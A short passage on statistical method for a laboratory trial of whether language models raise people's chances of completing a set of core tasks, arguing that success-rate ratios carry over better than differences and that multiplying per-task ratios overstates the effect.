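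A ratio is more likely than a difference to carry over to real attempts, provided that the AI system has no effect at the missing stages. A report that relies on a ratio should state that assumption, say what the comparison group could use, and give that group's success rate. In the laboratory trial, the ratio for the core tasks was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval includes the forecasters' predicted ratio of 2.25. The data rule out their prediction as a difference but not as a ratio, so a report that gave only one would mislead its readers.

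The ratio of 1.42 applies to a typical task, not the whole project. Hong and colleagues' statistical model estimates that language models make completing all three core tasks 1.32 times as likely, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying 1.42 across the three tasks would give about 2.9, more than twice the model's estimate.
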